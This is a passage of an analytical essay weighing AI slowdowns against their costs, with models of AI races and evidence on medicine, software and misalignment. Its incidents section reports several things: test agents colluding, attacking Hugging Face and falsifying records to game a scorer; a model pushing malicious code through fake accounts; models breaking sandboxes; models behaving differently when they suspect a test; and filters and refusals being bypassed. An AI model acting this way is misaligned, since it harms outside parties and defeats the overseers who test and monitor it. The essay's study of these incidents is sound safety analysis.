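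Tan suggests two remedies: making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the numerical example, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the value of AGI for the suicide region to disappear. Few winners would give up that much voluntarily, so both sides would have to make a binding agreement to share before either knew who would win.

### When rivals can see and respond

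Real developers choose their speed repeatedly and can change course when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause up to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, advances more slowly than that maximum. There is danger only when the leading company's capability exceeds the threshold, and then both companies risk losing their profits permanently. Pacing means that both companies advance together at the same speed as the threshold.

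Suppose full-speed progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 40% a year, equally fast progress by its rival lowers them at 20% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by half the difference between 40% and 20%, or 10 percentage points a year. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and below 10% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger. Permanent pacing is then not an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by breaking away.

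A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 40%, or 20% a year. If the hazard is above 20%, the leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would then prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

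These cutoffs are high because the companies count only their own profits. If a company also cared about the people a disaster would kill, it would accept pacing at a much lower hazard. Faster safety research also lowers the cutoffs. They fall to 2% and 4% if safety advances at 90% of full speed, because the companies then give up little growth by pacing. When the hazard increases with the distance above the threshold, patient companies have more reason to accept pacing than impatient ones, which care less about the greater dangers that come later in a race.

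Pacing also has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. After that, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long and is so dangerous that the companies do better to keep racing. The threat of a future race can restrain them only while they still have a safe position to protect.

Companies can also cheat by hiding what they have built. In another version of the model, a company's rival sees its progress only when the company deploys a system, some time after building it. A longer lag lets a cheating company build a larger lead before its rival responds. With the profit rates above, safety at half of full speed, a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard of 11%, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about eight months. At a hazard of 15%, the lag can be up to about four years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag,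 which is a strategic reason to give evaluators the access that Amodei has promised them.

### When transparency backfires

Quicker information doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can never restart once they stop, and the only danger is the step hazard of building stronger systems. The paper first assumes that each company sees immediately when the other stops. Even then, competition makes both go further than they would without it. In one example, each company's profits grow with its own technology and market share. If the shares were always equal, the paper's formulas imply that development would stop after a cumulative disaster risk of 22%. If the shares depend moderately on who is ahead, there is an equilibrium in which both companies stop only after a cumulative risk of 78%.

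In the next version of the model, news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, a company that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps adding to the danger. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Shorter delays rule out this equilibrium, but each company is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

The outcome also depends on trust, meaning the probability a company gives to its rival being rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study the case where the danger is high enough that each company would want to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

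Transparency can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because a modest improvement in monitoring can make companies less willing to stop building. When news of whether a rival has stopped arrives slowly, a company that hopes its rival will stop may as well stop too, because waiting for confirmation would mean months of added danger. Somewhat faster news shortens that wait, so each company prefers to keep building until it sees the other stop, and the equilibrium in which both stop immediately disappears. That equilibrium returns when news is fast enough that whichever company stops first can count on the other to follow almost at once.

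This problem depends partly on the rule that nobody can restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats, and shorter lags make pacing easier to sustain. Companies might therefore accept a pause more readily if they may lift it when a rival breaks it. Armstrong and colleagues warned about a different kind of information, knowledge of how capable each rival is. That knowledge can hurt because a developer that knows it is narrowly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

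### One company's restraint and a common rule

If one company slows down without an agreement, its rivals could either slow down or speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, because they no longer need to go so fast to keep up. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. For a small slowdown among N companies, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two companies, the rival always slows down. The threshold is three times a company's value without the prize when there are three companies, and eight times when there are four.

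Either way, in Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. A company that adopted the slow pace voluntarily would also gain by speeding up again. This supports part of the racers' objection, since a company that slows down alone loses more than it gains in safety. It also explains why companies might want a government to limit them all. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about executives who call for regulation while spending billions on development. They may want relief from the pressure to cut corners, even if they aren't trying to serve the public.

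A rule about safety alone wouldn't remove the pressure to race. In Gan's model, three companies must each spend 25% of their compute on safety research. They respond by taking compute from customers and raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to about 4% if the companies also had to keep to the common pace. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to have the same weakness because it doesn't limit speed.

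If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and any extra research would increase the danger from a frontier they all share. In Gan's model, they would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, even without a limit on speed. Real companies publish late and keep some results private, which brings back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also read what they publish, so a policy that ended the race within one country might help another country catch up.

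## Evidence on the benefits that delay would postpone

In the models so far, the benefits that people would give up by slowing AI down, such as the 1,400 years of extra life in Bostrom's timing models, are mostly assumed rather than measured. Clinical trials, crash records and economic statistics now allow a rough check on such assumptions, at least for existing AI.

### What a day of delay costs

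About 170,000 people die each day. If a slowdown holds back the frontier by one day, the number of extra deaths is roughly

170,000 × s × r,

where s is the share of deaths that more capable AI would prevent and existing AI would not, and r is the number of days by which the resulting treatments arrive later. Bostrom's assumed death rates before and after a launch imply an s of 97%, and his basic model sets r at 1.

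If medical progress also depends on things other than AI, r is smaller. When drug candidates have to wait for a place in a trial, one that is ready a month sooner may simply wait a month longer. Suppose that s is 30% and r is 0.25. Each day of delay would then lead to 12,750 deaths that faster AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if faster AI would have saved everyone. These values of s and r are invented, and nobody has measured either, but the record of AI in medicine gives some idea of both.

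### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

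It is debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Nimbus, which found the compound in 2020, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Psoriasis, the disease the drug targets, kills few people, so its approval would be weak evidence of how many of the 170,000 daily deaths AI could prevent.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a clearer case. The company used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this stage took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on a placebo.

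In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in its final round of trials. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. On that schedule, this one trial would take about twice as long as discovering the drug did.

Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics that never got past an early trial. Another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*, adds a drug from Recursion that showed limited efficacy and one that Exscientia abandoned after a competitor's data looked poor. Most conventional drugs fail too, so a list of failures is of little use without a success rate to compare it with.

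### Where drugs fail

Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials test whether it seems to work, and Phase III trials compare it with the alternatives in many more patients. The table compares the FDA's typical figures, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, with the results that *Redefining drug discovery* reports for AI-discovered molecules up to 2023.

| Phase | Share of all drugs that move on | AI-discovered molecules |
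|---|---|---|
| I | about 70% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| II | about 33% | about 40%, from a smaller sample |
| III | 25% to 30% | too few to say |

The Phase I result looks good, but 24 molecules is a small sample. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%, and the FDA's typical rate is just inside that range. The advantage looks larger against the 40% to 65% that *Redefining drug discovery* uses as its historical comparison. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes another explanation, from Andreas Bender and colleagues, that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

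Even a real advantage in Phase I would add few new medicines. At the FDA's success rates, with 27.5% for Phase III, about 6.4% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Raising the Phase I rate to 88% would increase this to 7.9%, while doubling the Phase II rate instead would increase it to almost 13%.

In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz explains why AI has helped least with the parts of drug research that matter most. AI works well when researchers have plenty of relevant data, a precise goal, and quick, cheap and trustworthy feedback. Finding molecules that bind to a protein comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but predicting whether blocking that protein will help a patient does not, because the same experiment can give different answers in different cells or even different laboratories. Shaywitz and his co-authors on a paper about this problem,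 including Bender, call the evidence of clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited" and point out that genomics and other major advances did not obviously make drug research more productive overall.

### Trials, manufacturing and access

If AI produces more drug candidates without making them more likely to work, they pile up before Phase II trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to sports cars stuck behind a slow toll booth. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, cancer drugs spend an average of 10.8 years in trials, and fewer than 5% get through. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that AI would probably help with statistics and paperwork but not with the expensive work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

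Governments can shorten some of these waits without better AI. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. American regulators authorized it 11 months later, after companies had used public money to run trials and build up manufacturing at the same time. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

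Many people also die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. Margaret Kruk and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated that poor care or a lack of care caused 8.6 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2016, about one in seven deaths worldwide. Such patients don't need AI to discover a cure, though advanced AI might help them by making their countries richer.

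Faster discovery therefore brings medicines forward by less than the time it saves, so r is probably well below 1 for AI that only proposes candidate drugs. An AI that could predict which drugs will work would have a much larger effect, because it would raise the Phase II success rate.

### Benefits from wider use

Slowing frontier AI development postpones only the benefits that need more capable AI. Wider use of existing systems can still bring other benefits, including several of the best-measured ones.

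By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. If every vehicle in the world had 82% fewer injury crashes, and deaths fell in proportion, about 2,700 fewer people would die each day, or 1.6% of the 170,000 who die daily from all causes. However, Waymo's cars have not been shown to be this safe on most of the world's roads, and California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure.

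Google DeepMind's hurricane model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). This gives people an extra day to prepare. Neither DeepMind's weather model nor Waymo's driving system is a general-purpose frontier model, so a government could slow frontier models without directly slowing these. It might still slow them indirectly, because specialized systems often borrow methods from general-purpose ones.

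Randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools made small gains with Khan Academy's online lessons, whether or not the lessons came with an AI tutor.

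*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The trials differ too much in students, subjects and software to show why their results differ. In Tennessee, though, the students seldom used the tutor, and a more capable model might not have changed that.

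Some slowdowns would speed up wider use of AI, such as a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Gan's safest plan would instead leave customers without AI services for 30 months, so they would also lose the benefits of existing models.

### Software and productivity

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, and they now write much more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm reversed did not rise.

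More code has not led to a similar increase in useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. As in medicine, AI speeds up one stage of the work, and the other stages limit the result. Download counts can understate the benefit because firms write a lot of software for their own use.

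American statistics show no clear jump in productivity either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026), but that figure includes spending on new data centers, which is part of the cost of AI. Neither number shows what would have happened without AI, and firms often take years to reorganize their work around a new technology.

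### Benefits that need stronger models

Mathematics provides the best evidence that more capable models can do things that wider use of older models cannot. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong user called djbinder listed the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Between about June and early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 of them were resolved. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

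Some of the year's most striking results came from companies' unreleased models. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. An internal Anthropic model found a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. If the companies had stopped building stronger models a year earlier, mathematicians would probably still be waiting for most of these results.

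The practical benefits are harder to see. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams give the new method's running time as proportional to n<sup>1.9992</sup> instead of n<sup>2</sup>, where n is the length of the list. Even for a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the time, before counting overhead. The proof matters because many computer scientists had believed that no such method existed.

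People who want to accelerate AI can reply that AI progress in medicine will follow its progress in mathematics. They can argue that hard diseases have resisted treatment because human biology is too complicated for people and current AI to understand, and that stronger models will make these diseases treatable. This reply addresses the main weakness in the drug record, the low success rate in Phase II trials.

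A computer can check a proof quickly, but checking a prediction about a disease takes months or years of observing patients. Stronger models might learn more from existing biological data or design better experiments, but they would still need results from cells and people. Robert Nelsen, an investor who expects AI to transform drug development, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry first needs more data and faster regulation. Researchers and governments can start on both while frontier AI development slows down.

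The drug trials cannot settle this disagreement, because they test drugs discovered with older AI. Nimbus found zasocitinib two years before ChatGPT existed, and every molecule in the Phase I count had finished that phase by the end of 2023. If researchers used today's best models to choose a new target now, and discovery took 18 months, as it did for rentosertib, Phase II results would arrive between about 2029 and 2031. By then, today's models will also be outdated, unless AI development has slowed.

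## Evidence on misalignment from incidents and tests

Evidence about misalignment arrives faster than evidence about new drugs, because developers test each model before release and failures can show up within days. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong and the models attacked real companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them, and it sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

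The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject those answers. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check the record of their work, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

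More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack, although their written reasoning showed they knew it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. Agents had falsified small entries in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, agents planned such tampering to deceive the scorer, not people. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for its name so people could honor it.

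The damage was small. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, some internal credentials and a database, among other systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the software it shipped.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it had lowered the models' guardrails to test them, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). This is the basis for a reassuring interpretation, in which the agents were only trying to score well on a hacking test with reduced safeguards and tasks that couldn't be solved. But OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found a way to communicate in May and caused an outage in early July. The company missed several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

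Amodei grants that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but he argues that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

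METR couldn't settle this disagreement because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's models and real targets

Other companies' models have attacked real targets too. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Its testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed and then got into a security company's database.

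Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet they could see was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

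The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

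*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of that test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

Anthropic's tests did not predict these incidents. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved better than almost all earlier Claude models, and it rated the model's alignment risk "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). After the incidents, Anthropic raised the rating for its next model in the series to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

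### Falling failure rates

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In a simulation of the incident with the malicious software, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

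The improvement did not come from making the models weaker. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training and has some evidence for this. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on.

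The drop from 39% to 3.1% probably overstates the trend, however, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an unusually bad case. The rate hardly changed between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

### When a model suspects a test

Good test results are less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a stricter measure, based on signs inside the model that suspicion of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure on this measure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5.

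Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in a share a of scenarios, the test will measure a rate of

(1 − a) × r.

With a measured rate of 3.1%, r is 5.4% if a is 43%, but 78% if a is 96%. The 78% is a worst case rather than an estimate, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently, and AISI's 96% comes from different scenarios and an earlier version of the model. But the gap between the two figures shows how much depends on the effect of suspicion, and cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing about the size or direction of that effect.

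Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. In the copy of the malicious-software incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model that believes this might attack more freely in a test than in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests.

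*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. UK AISI called the results encouraging, but warned that the tests might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

### From an incident to a probability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to estimate the overall level of risk from evidence like this. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the report considers misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each, the risk is roughly the chance the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause, times the chance nobody prevents that harm. Known misalignment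 certainly exists, so the case that it poses little risk depends on the other two factors.

The most important assumption is that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Finding no serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one only if this assumption is right, and is otherwise almost no evidence. Anthropic lists the assumption among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

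Using the Hugging Face attack to estimate the probability of catastrophe requires several further judgments. The table gives invented answers for two people. Each probability assumes that the rows above it are true.

| What would have to happen | Worried person | Relaxed person |
|---|---|---|
| Later models still break rules to finish tasks in ordinary use | 80% | 20% |
| Some of these models are capable of irreversible harm | 70% | 50% |
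| One of them attempts something on that scale | 30% | 5% |
| People and safeguards fail to stop it | 40% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by this route | 6.7% | 0.05% |

The two people's estimates differ by at most a factor of six on any row, but their final answers differ by a factor of more than 130. The attack is mainly evidence about the first row. It is also some evidence about the last row, since OpenAI missed early warnings, but those agents had far less power to resist being stopped than a superintelligence would. Even Amodei's botnet, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would not by itself be irreversible. The table also covers only one route and leaves out a model that behaves perfectly until it is sure of winning.

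These differences are large enough to decide whether delay is worthwhile. If the catastrophe is extinction, a year's delay breaks even in the simple count of living people when it lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points. By that measure, the worried person should accept the delay if it removes about an eighth of the risk, but the relaxed person should refuse it even if it removes all of the risk.

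### Why one incident moves people in opposite directions

People can also disagree about whether the attack should raise or lower their estimates. Suppose two people each start with a 20% probability that misalignment will get worse as models improve. One thinks such an attack is three times as likely if misalignment will get worse as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and that person's probability rises to 43%. If the other thinks the attack is less likely if misalignment will get worse, their probability falls below 20%.

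The other person expects dangerously misaligned models to hide their intentions. To this person, a clumsy attack over a test score by agents that wrote down their reasoning looks more like a training flaw that developers can correct. If the attack is half as likely in a world where misalignment gets worse as in one where it doesn't, the odds that misalignment gets worse become 1 to 8, and the probability falls to 11%.

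Both people have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. To find out whose assumptions are better, investigators would need to know what caused the behavior. METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

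### Whether checking keeps up with capability

An incident can lead people to reduce the danger it reveals. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. AISI then restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and resumed most testing about two months later. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably block the behavior seen in its incidents, and it has added tests for that behavior. These responses fit Barnett's view that technologies become safe through use and repair, and the failures so far have caused little enough harm that people could learn from them.

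But developers can fix only the failures they notice. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects other gaps remain. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

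AISI has tracked the model properties that make such monitoring possible, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies quickly locked down their test environments, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

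Risk may not fall even if failure rates do. The drop from 39% to 3.1% makes failures about 12 times rarer per scenario. If agents did 12 times as much work, there would be about as many failures as before, and each could do more damage if the agents were more capable. In April, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model to date but was also more capable of working around restrictions.

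How long a failure goes unnoticed also matters. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. In the meantime, it had introduced two more powerful models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

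## Evidence on restricting access to powerful models

A model that never breaks a rule can still help a criminal who asks it to. One response that doesn't change the speed of development is for companies to build the strongest models they can but control who uses them. Security teams could then use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before hackers get a copy. The benefit depends on how long hackers have to wait and how much security teams get done in that time.

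### Staged release, vetting, filters and secured weights

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to others later, if at all. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing. The first users were Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large organizations, plus more than 40 smaller partners. Anthropic funded $100 million of their use, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so that they could repair their code before a similar model became widely available. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks and chain them together.

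Vetting means checking who a customer is before granting access. Misuse filters, or classifiers, are programs that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic combined the two in June. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters against high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

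Securing a model's weights protects against theft, which matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei had two reasons for delaying the training of Anthropic's next model, alignment and the wish to improve this security.

A filter has to withstand people who keep trying. If it blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore requires its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to be robust to "persistent attempts".

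One day after Fable 5 went on sale, somebody published a technique that allegedly bypassed its safeguards. Two days later, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered some of Anthropic's employees, and the company had to switch off both models for all customers worldwide, according to The Next Web. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for the public. If people could easily defeat the filters, the public version would be dangerous too.

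In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause costs Anthropic sales, so it is fairly good evidence that the company really doubts its classifiers. It also shows that access control can delay benefits just as a slowdown does, because customers have to wait for better classifiers before they can use a model that already exists.

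### Four ways around the controls

A developer can give up control of a model by publishing its weights. Anyone can then run the model privately, where the developer can't watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that a few repeat attempts got around the refusals.

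Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but they can also use it to copy abilities from a competitor's. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. The agencies describe a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They conclude that distillation significantly shortens the time these companies need to develop a frontier model and lowers the cost. Because distillation takes so many exchanges, it is much easier when a developer sells a model to everyone than when it sells only to 50 vetted organizations.

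Someone who stole a restricted model's weights would have its full capability the same day. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that restricting Mythos Preview significantly increased the incentive to steal it.

Finally, another company can develop the same capability independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from Anthropic's general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training on security tasks. Every leading developer is trying to improve those general abilities, so others are likely to produce a model that is good at hacking even if they don't set out to.

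### How many months restriction buys

The most important number for access control is the time between a capability's first appearance and when it becomes available to anyone. Researchers estimate it by testing an open model, finding the closed model that performed about as well, and comparing their release dates. AISI has done this for hacking, and so has CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. The research group Epoch AI has compared models' overall capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* collects the estimates. The table gives the results from all three groups.

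| Source | Open models tested | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Up to October 2025 | Overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

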